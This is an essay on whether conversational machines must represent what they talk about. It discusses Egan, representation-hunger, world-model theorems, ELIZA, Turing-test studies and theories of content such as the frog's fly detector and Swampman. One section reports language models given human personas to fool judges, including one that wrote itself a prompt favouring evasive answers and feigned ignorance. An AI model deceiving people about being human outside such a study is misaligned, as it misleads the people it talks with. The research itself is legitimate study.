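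Egan argues that nothing in a mechanism determines a single correct gloss. She imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states covary with the edges of objects. An exact duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that covary with shadows, and these help its owner to see just as well. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both. In her story, the book sells badly on Earth because readers want to know how they see edges. The glosses are equally sound, and theorists choose the one that suits their audience.

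The gloss allows for error, but only relative to a task. In dim light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally does to an edge. We can say that it has misrepresented the shadow, because it has failed at the task of seeing what is there, but it has computed the same function as always. Likewise, if a shopkeeper reports the wrong takings, the person in the room still adds correctly but gets the wrong total for the shops.

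Egan disagrees with Schweizer about mathematical content, but she supports the claims about determinacy and ownership no more than he does. Her definition of an adder requires only that some pairing of its states with numbers exists, and pairing the same states with powers of 2 makes the device a multiplier. She accepts that even mathematical content reflects what theorists find useful, and she says that computational states lack the marks of intrinsic content. She doesn't consider this a defect, because a theory meant to explain how anything comes to have content shouldn't assume content at the start.

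The person in the room can add the numbers on the sheet without knowing whether they describe shops or towns. In a Turing test, a judge can ask which they describe, and then why one of the shops took in so little money on a Monday, so it is harder to leave the machine's subject matter to a gloss.

### Talking about things that are not there

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks are "representation-hungry". They were replying to researchers who had built simple robots that steered by reacting directly to their surroundings, without an internal model, and who concluded that intelligence in general might need no representations. Clark and Toribio objected that these robots always had a signal to react to. Representation-hungry tasks depend on something *absent*, which gives off no signal, or on an *abstract* property, shared by things that have little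 in common physically. The pope's ring and robes, for example, share the property of belonging to the pope.

In one of their examples, high-ranking female macaques tend to support the monkeys that groom them, so it is wise not to fight a monkey that has been grooming one. Macaques often do avoid such fights, even long after the grooming has ended. An obvious explanation is that something inside them stands in for what they saw.

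By these definitions, nearly all conversation is representation-hungry. When Turing's interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the machine receives only the typed words and no signal from the bridge itself. This gives the representation claim some support that Levesque's argument did not. A machine that can talk about absent things has to get its information from somewhere, and an internal stand-in is a natural candidate for the source.

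Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that a thing's absence alone is no reason to posit a representation of it. They describe a woman who has to walk around a sideboard in her hallway. One day someone removes it, and she still takes the same curved path, perhaps because the lights are off. If her behaviour didn't involve a representation when the sideboard was there, removing the sideboard can't have created one.

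They say the same about imagination. Many researchers think that imagining something partly repeats what we do when we see it, including the eye movements. On this view, if seeing doesn't require representations, neither does imagining. So the argument depends on what we say about simpler abilities like perception, and pointing out that we can think about absent things doesn't advance it.

The sideboard example works because the woman repeats a movement that she learned while the sideboard was there. But in a conversation, a judge could ask whether the sideboard would fit through the kitchen door on its side, and no learned movement would provide the answer. The hard part is using the same information to answer new questions, as SHRDLU did in its small world of blocks. Degenaar and Myin deliberately leave open other reasons for positing representations, so their reply doesn't rule out this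 one.

Another criticism concerns what a representation is. Farid Zahnoun uses "reified" for the idea that representations are concrete things located inside a system. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, applies the word to Clark and Toribio, who look for physical stand-ins in the head. Some philosophers who reject such stand-ins accept that a person thinks about a bridge, and deny only that any item inside the person carries that content. If they are right, a machine might converse about the bridge, and even have thoughts about it, without containing representations in the sense that the representation claim requires.

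Facchin also thinks Degenaar, Myin and Zahnoun misread Clark and Toribio's argument as a proof that representations are necessary. Clark and Toribio said only that nobody had yet explained these tasks without representations, and they allowed that somebody might. In his view, even this weaker challenge rests on the false assumption that when a thing is absent or abstract, the surroundings generally don't provide information about it.

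Facchin describes a tourist, Benedetta, who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan Cathedral on her first visit to the city. She can't see the cathedral and has no mental map of the route. She gets there by following signs, reading a metro map and perhaps asking people. Other examples depend less on human help. Some wasps mark the places they have visited with chemicals, so they don't need to remember them. He also cites a small neural network that learned to tell undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. It had no layer between input and output, where researchers would normally look for its representations.

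Facchin adds that the challenge, if sound, would prove too much. Those who believe in representations generally hold that even seeing is a response to something abstract, because a round image on the retina could come from a small ball nearby or a large one far away. Their opponents already have accounts of perception without representations, so by this standard they have met the challenge.

He claims only that this argument for representations fails, not that there are none. His point is persuasive about everyday life, but a Turing test is closer to the exceptions he sets aside. The machine gets only typed words. The transcript can serve as its record of what the judge has said, much as a chemical mark does for a wasp, but all it contains about the Forth Bridge is what the judge or the machine has mentioned. If the machine may search the web during the test, it is in Benedetta's position.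 But the signs that guide her are themselves representations, and their content is derived, since people wrote them. A machine that relied on such sources for everything would be evidence against the ownership claim, but not evidence that conversation is possible without representations.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

The arguments so far rest on examples, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its surroundings. This world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

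They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can fully observe which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between them never change.
- There are at least two possible actions, and the agent's choice is not random: it depends only on its goal and on what has happened so far.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

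The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways and watching which way it chooses. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability *P*. The agent can succeed by pressing a green button, then pressing the lever 100 times and having the door open at most 50 times. Or it can succeed by pressing a red button, then doing the same and having the door open more than 50 times. A competent agent will choose the likelier alternative, so we can infer from its choice whether the door opens more or less than half the time. We then repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent switches from red to green at about 70, then *P* is about 0.7.

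An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, so the estimate has some error. Richens and colleagues prove that it is no larger than this:

```
|estimate − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For a probability of 0.7 and goals of up to 101 steps, an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one gives an estimate within about 0.09 of the true value. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the margin of error falls to about 0.03. So an agent that handles long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

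Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents broke the assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at its task without its choices revealing anything definite about the probabilities.

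A conversation doesn't fit these assumptions well. The machine cannot observe what the judge is thinking, and it cannot return to an earlier state because neither party can take back what they have typed. Passing the test is also a single goal, although a judge could set many smaller tasks along the way. Even if the theorem did apply, the environment would be the conversation, so the recovered model would predict how the judge is likely to respond to a given remark. It need not contain anything about bridges.

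*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to build a model.

Another limitation is that the theorem concerns only an agent's *policy*, the actions it would take for each goal and history, however those actions are produced. An enormous table listing the right action for every case would have the same policy as an agent that planned ahead, so by this standard it would contain the same world model. But the table would have nothing like the carry, a state that later steps use. Richens and colleagues are clear that they have proved only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. To find out whether it does, researchers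 have to change the internal states that seem to hold the information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

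## ELIZA and GPT-4.5 in a real Turing test

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA is a short set of rules, so anyone can find out what its internal states do by reading them, without running experiments. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, plays a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. Some sixty years after Weizenbaum wrote it, ELIZA competed in a Turing test with several large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues. ELIZA's score gives a rough idea of how well a program can do in the test without representing anything it talks about.

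### How ELIZA composes a reply

Suppose a user types "My boyfriend made me come here", which is close to a line in Weizenbaum's sample conversation.

1. ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one decides which rules apply. Here it is "my", with a rank of 2. If the user had also mentioned a computer, that word's rank of 50 would have won, and ELIZA might have asked whether computers worried her.
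2. It swaps the pronouns, which turns the sentence into "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It looks for a template that fits. One template for this keyword accepts any sentence containing "your" and picks out whatever follows that word.
4. It puts those words into a reply pattern. The first pattern gives "Your boyfriend made you come here". The next time the template fits, ELIZA uses a pattern that begins "Why do you say your".
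5. It makes a second phrase out of the same words and stores it for later.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or with a phrase it stored earlier. Near the end of Weizenbaum's sample, the user types "Bullies", for which ELIZA has no rule. ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, as if it had seen a connection. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes a similar moment with a user who was pretending to be Hamlet. ELIZA repeated an earlier remark, and the chance combination gave the user a new thought about the play. Rapaport thinks we learn more about the user from this than about ELIZA.

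These rules treat the word "boyfriend" as a string of letters, so ELIZA would handle "My blicket made me come here" the same way. If the user later says that she has never had a boyfriend, no rule compares the two statements, so nothing in the program can be wrong about the boyfriend. The stored phrase does stand in for something absent, but only for an earlier sentence.

One feature of the script looks a little like knowledge. Weizenbaum tagged words such as "mother" and "father" as family words, so a remark about the user's mother may bring the reply "Tell me more about your family". But ELIZA uses the tag only to select a template, never to work anything out about the mother. If the tag means "relative", that is because Weizenbaum gave it that meaning. ELIZA is therefore a fair example of a program that has no representations of what it discusses.

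ELIZA builds its replies from reusable parts, so it isn't a lookup table. It has the kind of structure the structure claim requires but lacks what the representation claim adds. If a program like this passed a Turing test, the representation claim would be false even in its practical sense.

### The experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with a judge, a human witness and a machine witness. They first circulated their results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants through the research website Prolific. The judge exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with both witnesses at once on a split screen and had to say within five minutes which was the person. Participants judged four rounds and played the human witness in four others,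 and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

The language models received a prompt, a set of written instructions given before the conversation. The basic prompt said that the model was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also supplied background, including the rules of the game and recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA instead ran a version of the DOCTOR script.

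A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. If judges guessed at random, the rate would be about 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
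| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human almost three times out of four. A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't paying attention, and Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. The judges usually rejected ELIZA, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

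To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, and both language models passed again. The fair comparison is with the earlier online group. LLaMa-3.1 fell from 65% in that group to 56%, and ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both fit the idea that extra time helps the judge.

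### Whether the conversations were open-ended

Apart from the limits on time and length, the rules of these games allowed the open-ended conversation that the argument's first premise assumes, but the judges made little use of that freedom. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the witness's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's interrogator did with his sonnet and chess problem, in only 12%. The typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, four of them from the judge, which left room for at most three follow-up questions.

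A defender of the premise can reply that the machine had to be ready for any question. That is true of a machine with a general capacity for conversation, but a win rate reflects only the questions that judges asked. Questions about someone's day are also easy to predict, so Shieber's argument from random sampling gives the defender little help. Even his limit on lookup tables is less secure here, because his 27 seconds of speech amount to about 90 words and four short messages may contain fewer, although the table would still be far too big to build.

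The persona narrows the conversation further, because nobody expects a shy young person to write a sonnet on request. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Rigorous Turing Test* about Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot whose developers modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may have excused its poor conversation because of this persona. A language model also has to feign ignorance of things most people don't know, since judges in the San Diego games who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

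GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the basic prompt and 73% with the persona. Jones and Bergen argue, correctly, that this doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and further training could produce the same behaviour without a prompt. But the persona contained instructions on how to behave and no information about bridges or chess, so GPT-4.5's score roughly doubled with no change in its ability to discuss them.

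The near tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, although GPT-4o can answer questions on many subjects and ELIZA can't answer any. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier study by the same researchers, ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and some set-ups of GPT-4. Many of the judges who took ELIZA for a person did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one said that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

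Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This argument is less convincing when the conversation is small talk. If both witnesses give sensible answers about their weekend, the judge may decide on style alone, and linguistic style was the reason judges gave most often for their verdicts.

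The passes are still some evidence about what is inside the models. A single win shows very little, since ELIZA won 31 of its 133 five-minute games, but a high win rate over many games shows more. A program that wins 23% of its games has less than one chance in a hundred million of winning at least half of a hundred games, so the models with personas must have been doing something that ELIZA does not. The win rates don't show whether that involved representing the things under discussion or only a much better command of style.

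### Longer and tougher tests

Rapaport takes from Dennett a distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats with the machine and accepts it, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert looks for its weaknesses. Most of the San Diego games were closer to friendly conversation.

Short, friendly chats fool many people. *Human or Not?*, an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model, attracted over 1.5 million players. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players correctly identified bots in only 60% of their games against them. By contrast, Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and included a human witness for comparison, and only one of their 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain the positive results in other studies. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than any model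 that passed in San Diego, so their result doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of the model.

A newer test also had no time limit, and the model passed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to do worse than in English. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Colloquial language misled the judges most. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 assessments during the games, but only two of those were right, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

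Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write the persona prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The model in the Finnish study seems to have worked it out. Its prompt recommended unfinished sentences, forgotten details and evasive answers, all of which make it harder for a judge to get anything definite from the witness.

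The researchers helped the model by telling it how long the human's answer was. The games were long, but each participant acted as judge and witness at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions each. With 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who can pick out the person almost two times in three. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, but conversation was only one of its six tasks.

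A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a far more searching conversation. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. According to the rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

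- At least two of the three judges must believe that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 176 messages. Every candidate may invent a life story but must then keep it consistent. A judge could ask about a candidate's sister in the first ten minutes, spend an hour on other matters, and then ask how old the sister was when the family moved. ELIZA's stored phrases would not help it answer. A machine could answer if it had kept the earlier facts and could combine them. SHRDLU's entries looked like representations because it used them in this kind of way.

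The rules leave the choice of judges to a committee of three, on which Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat or a representative. They don't require expert judges, but Kapor's side can press for ones who will probe. A weakness of the format is that each trial produces only three verdicts, while the San Diego experiment collected more than a thousand. But for the argument about content, a few demanding interviews are more useful than many friendly ones, because the premise is about how far a conversation can range.

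### What a mimic's behaviour can prove

All these machines were set up to seem human, which raises a different doubt about what their success can tell us. Schwitzgebel (2026) develops this doubt into his Mimicry Argument in *AI and Consciousness*. He begins with viceroy butterflies, whose wings resemble those of monarchs. Predators avoid monarchs because they are toxic, and the viceroy has its pattern because predators then avoid it too. A predator that knew this could no longer infer from the pattern that the butterfly was toxic. The viceroy might still be toxic, but establishing that would require other evidence.

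According to Schwitzgebel, language models such as GPT-3, which learned only to continue human text, fit this description. They produce sentences that resemble ours and that readers treat as meaningful. We can infer that people are conscious from the meaningful sentences they produce, but we can't infer the same about a machine once we know that it produces its sentences because they resemble ours. The argument shows only that fluent text is not enough to establish consciousness, so the machine may still be conscious.

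Not every AI system is a mimic in this sense. A calculator follows the rules of arithmetic rather than copying human behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, became strong by playing against itself, and its training rewarded winning rather than resembling a Go player. Newer language models fall in between, because part of their training rewards correct or helpful answers. Schwitzgebel says the argument applies less straightforwardly to them, but he still thinks doubt is warranted because imitation of human text remains the best explanation of how they sound.

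He applies the argument to linguistic understanding as well as consciousness, and it naturally extends to content. When a person talks sensibly about a bridge, we infer that they are thinking about the bridge. That inference fails if a machine talks sensibly because it was built to sound like a person. For example, ELIZA sounds like a therapist but has no state that is about the patient's boyfriend. GPT-4.5's slang is another example, because it was part of a persona and was meant for the judge to notice.

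A butterfly can grow the wing pattern without the poison because neither is needed to make the other, but it is much less clear that a machine could correctly answer unforeseen questions without containing any information about their subject. A device that perfectly imitated a calculator, for sums of any length, would have to add, as Levesque argued about his rulebook. The Mimicry Argument undermines the inference that a machine has thoughts because it talks like people, who have them. It does not undermine the inference that a machine must represent the things its replies concern because nothing could produce those replies otherwise.

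How much a conversation can show about whether a model has thoughts depends on what the judge asks. Small talk demands little of the model, so anyone who infers from the San Diego results that GPT-4.5 has thoughts about the subjects it discusses is relying mostly on its resemblance to a human speaker. Schwitzgebel's objection applies fully to that inference, but it would be weaker after a two-hour interview full of follow-up questions. Researchers can also avoid the problem by examining a model's internal states directly.

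The ownership claim is harder to assess in this way. If a machine learned its words by imitating people, it doesn't follow that the content of those words is borrowed. Children also learn words by imitation, and Schwitzgebel doesn't count them as mimics. If a child hears an adult call something a "blicket" and repeats the word, the best explanation is that the child now knows the thing is a blicket.

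### If only the verdict matters

Rapaport thinks that how a machine passes the test is irrelevant to judging it. He reads Turing as replacing the question of what intelligence is with the question of whether we take a machine to be intelligent. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which the winner depends on the judges' tastes and on the other dishes. We don't examine people's neurons before we call them intelligent, and a judge in a Turing test likewise has only the output as evidence.

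He illustrates this with Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. A language model's output is like the trail, and the judge is like the observer who sees a portrait in it. If this comparison is right, the output has only derived content. The judge's interpretation also can't give content to the machine's internal states, because the judge never sees them. So the judge's verdict doesn't establish whether the machine has the representations that passing is claimed to require.

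Rapaport doesn't deny that internal processing matters in other ways, and he includes some of it in his list of what an expert judge should look for. The list includes planning, memory, care about truth and a model of the world, though he doesn't insist that a machine have every item. In a footnote, he says that having a model of the world requires internal representatives of external objects. A machine might then need representations to satisfy the most demanding judges, though not to charm the public. He thinks that the public has already accepted language models and that experts should demand more.

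His main concern is the practical problem that people believe what these systems tell them. He once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier and got an AI-written overview of an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor at George Washington University. He was impressed until he found out that there are two David Alan Griers. We can't tell from the overview whether the system failed to distinguish the two men or kept them separate internally and then combined their descriptions. If it had kept them separate, a follow-up question about the professor's books might have cleared up the confusion. Otherwise, the question would probably have produced more of the false biography.

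## The frog's fly detector: when a signal is about what it tracks

A doubt like the one about the two David Alan Griers arises in a much simpler case that philosophers have argued about for decades, a group of nerve cells in the frog's eye. The cells respond to flies but also to other things, and it is hard to say which of these a cell's signal is about.

### What the cells respond to

A frog hunts by sight but seems to ignore anything that keeps still. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving. It will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, such as a dangling bit of meat.

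"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" reports recordings from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve, made while small objects moved in front of the frog. The experimenters moved the objects along the inside of an aluminium hemisphere with a magnet on the outside. They found four kinds of fibre. One responds to edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called "net convexity detectors", responds to small dark objects.

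A convexity detector fires when an object no more than about three degrees across passes through its part of the visual field. It doesn't respond to a dark square eight degrees wide if a flat side enters first, but responds well if a corner does. In one demonstration, the detector didn't fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It fired when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The experimenters were tempted to call these detectors "bug perceivers", in a passage that Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reprints. But a fly-sized object was enough to make the detector fire, so a pellet of the right size should work as well as a fly.

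### One signal and four candidates

Some invented numbers show how little the cell's reliability settles. Suppose that 1,000 moving things pass a frog in a week:

- 80 flies
- 10 other edible insects
- 5 pellets
- 5 distant birds, which look small from where the frog sits
- 900 large things nearby, such as leaves

Suppose also that the cell fires exactly when a small dark patch moves across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It therefore fires 100 times, at everything except the 900 large things.

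| What the signal might be about | How often it is there, out of all 1,000 cases | How often it is there when the cell fires |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 8% | 80% |
| Food | 9% | 90% |
| A small dark thing | 9.5% | 95% |
| A small dark patch on the retina | 10% | 100% |

The cell covaries strongly with all four. Each becomes exactly ten times as likely when the cell fires. If we pick the one with the highest percentage, the signal is about a patch on the frog's retina rather than anything in the pond. Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013) gives a similar example, in which an internal state covaries roughly with predators and more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the retina, although predators are the more plausible content.

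Suppose a child flicks another 300 pellets past the frog. The cell has now fired 400 times in all, and only 20% of those firings were at flies. If content were simply covariation, the extra pellets would have changed what the frog's signal was about, even though nothing about the frog has changed.

### Why covariation is not enough

Covariation is also too common to be sufficient for representation. Smoke covaries with fire, and the number of rings in a tree with its age. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) mentions the firing pin of a gun, whose state covaries with the position of the trigger. Few people would say the pin represents the trigger.

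Mann and Pain (2021) point out in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that a correlation summarises many individual pairings, such as this tree's rings with this tree's age. Correlation therefore also comes in degrees, but a stronger correlation isn't always a better candidate for content. For example, an animal's alarm might be about predators even if it usually goes off when there aren't any.

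On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The most serious problem with this theory is that it rules out error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the thought, the theory implies that the thought means "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The frog's signal would likewise mean "fly or other insect or pellet or distant bird", so the frog could never be wrong.

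### What the signal is for

Fred Dretske's solution was that a representation is about whatever it has the *function* of indicating. In his strict sense of "indicate", a state indicates a fact only if, given local conditions, the state never occurs without the fact. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in the neighbourhood. If squirrels started ringing them too, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that a person was there.

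The function comes from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive, and a diseased heart keeps this function even when it can't perform it. In the same way, a cell could have the function of indicating flies and fail to perform it by firing at a passing pellet.

Dretske saw a weak point in this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their deaths. Their upward movement looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The same question arises for the frog's cells, because they helped frogs to eat *by* responding to small dark things. In the invented pond, only the patch on the retina passes Dretske's strict test,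 unless we rule out the pellets and birds as abnormal conditions.

Dretske tried limiting determinate content to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so each creature has only a finite list of detection methods, and its states might be about whatever is on that list. The restriction also seems to exclude inborn detectors, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

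Karen Neander offered a better version, on which a perceptual state is about whatever the visual system has the function of responding to. The frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutrition, so evolution can't have favoured it for detecting nutrition. The signal therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing". It doesn't mean a patch on the retina, because the eye responds to the patch as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts her view with theories on which the function is to covary with something rather than to be caused by it.

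Neander's answer fits what the cells do, but it means a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still make errors in other cases. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

### Which causes depend on which

Fodor argued that evolution could not determine what the frog's signal means. If flies and small dark things always go together in a frog's habitat, snapping at either is equally useful, so we can describe the signal's function either way. Defenders of functions reply that natural selection favours a trait because of what it causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but selection favoured them because they pump. This reply works for hearts because thumping did nothing for survival. It helps less with the frog, since it helped frogs survive that flies were small and dark as well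 as nutritious.

Fodor's own theory doesn't rely on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Its central idea is that some things cause a mental state only because other things do. Crumpled paper, for example, sets off thoughts of cats only because cats do. If cats didn't set off the thought, paper wouldn't either, but cats still would if paper didn't. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought is about cats.

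For the frog, this test favours the small dark thing over the fly. If small dark things stopped setting off the cell, flies would stop setting it off too. But if every fly turned white and no longer set it off, small dark pellets still would. Unfortunately, the same reasoning seems to favour patches on the retina over small dark things, since small dark things set off the cell only because those patches do.

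Shea makes the more basic objection that Fodor never explained why one cause depends on the other. In the cat example, the obvious explanation is that the thought *means* "cat" and the paper looks like a cat. But that explanation relies on the thought's content, which the theory was supposed to derive from the dependence.

### Who uses the signal

Ruth Millikan explains the signal's meaning by how the frog uses it. When the cell fires, the system that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer, makes the frog snap. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them, so on her account the signal means that food is there. A signal triggered by a pellet is false.

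Her theory works well for unreliable signals. After the child adds extra pellets, fewer than a quarter of the firings are at food, but the signal still means food, because the firings at food explain why frogs have the detector. The theory also gives a reason to say the signal is about things in the pond rather than patches on the retina, since only things in the pond can feed the frog.

One objection to Millikan's method is that it makes the content too specific. A diseased fly doesn't help the frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is about to eat the frog. So perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She can exclude conditions that are always present, such as gravity, because they don't vary with the signal. But that reason doesn't exclude infections and crows, which are present only some of the time.

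Paul Pietroski objects with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning towards the red of the sunrise. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way and is not about red, even in kimu that have never seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts this result. Her theory explains why the mechanism exists, but it seems a poor guide to how things look to the kimu.

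Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, lists more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing. Frances Egan, whose mechanism for edges and shadows raised a similar problem, likewise says in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that existing theories of information and function can't pick out content as precise as we take our thoughts to have. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think this indeterminacy is harmless in creatures as simple as frogs.

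They are probably right about frogs, which treat flies and small pellets alike when snapping at them. But a judge in a Turing test could ask whether a frog can live on pellets. A machine with a single state for both flies and pellets would have trouble answering, so conversation requires finer distinctions than catching flies does. Still, these distinctions may not settle whether the machine's states are about flies or only about the word "fly".

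### Content without a history

Dretske, Neander and Millikan all make content depend on the past. Donald Davidson imagined a creature without one, Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson produced by chance in a swamp accident. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends and family notice no difference. But natural selection didn't shape him, and he has never learned anything. If content comes from history, none of his states are about anything, even though his conversation sounds intelligent.

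Swampman would do as well in a Turing test as Davidson, but according to these historical theories he would not represent anything. So anyone who holds one of them must reject the representation claim in its logical sense. The claim is unaffected in its practical sense, since nobody expects such a coincidence.

Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske answered by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to produce a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the pointer on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He argued that the gauge can't be broken because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we want to call it broken. Millikan and Neander compare Swampman's thoughts to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth that looks like water but isn't.

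These replies show that first impressions can mislead us, but they don't show that content depends on history. They are also harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which already sounds like a state with content.

Shea has since suggested a compromise, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to language models. Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. The relevant history can therefore be short and need not involve evolution. A language model has no evolutionary history, but it does have a history of training, and content that came from training could still be intrinsic in the sense that matters for the ownership claim.

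### Maps and triggers

Robert Cummins looks for content in neither causes nor history. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, begins with an adding machine. Let *g* be the function that takes the machine from button presses to a display, and let *I* be an interpretation that pairs buttons and displays with numbers. The machine represents numbers if

```
g(x) = y   exactly when   +(I(x)) = I(y)
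```

If you press the buttons that stand for 3 and 5, you get the display that stands for 8, and so on for all the other sums. Cummins thinks there is nothing more to representing numbers than this. Even if someone had mislabelled the buttons, we could work out what they stood for from how the machine behaved.

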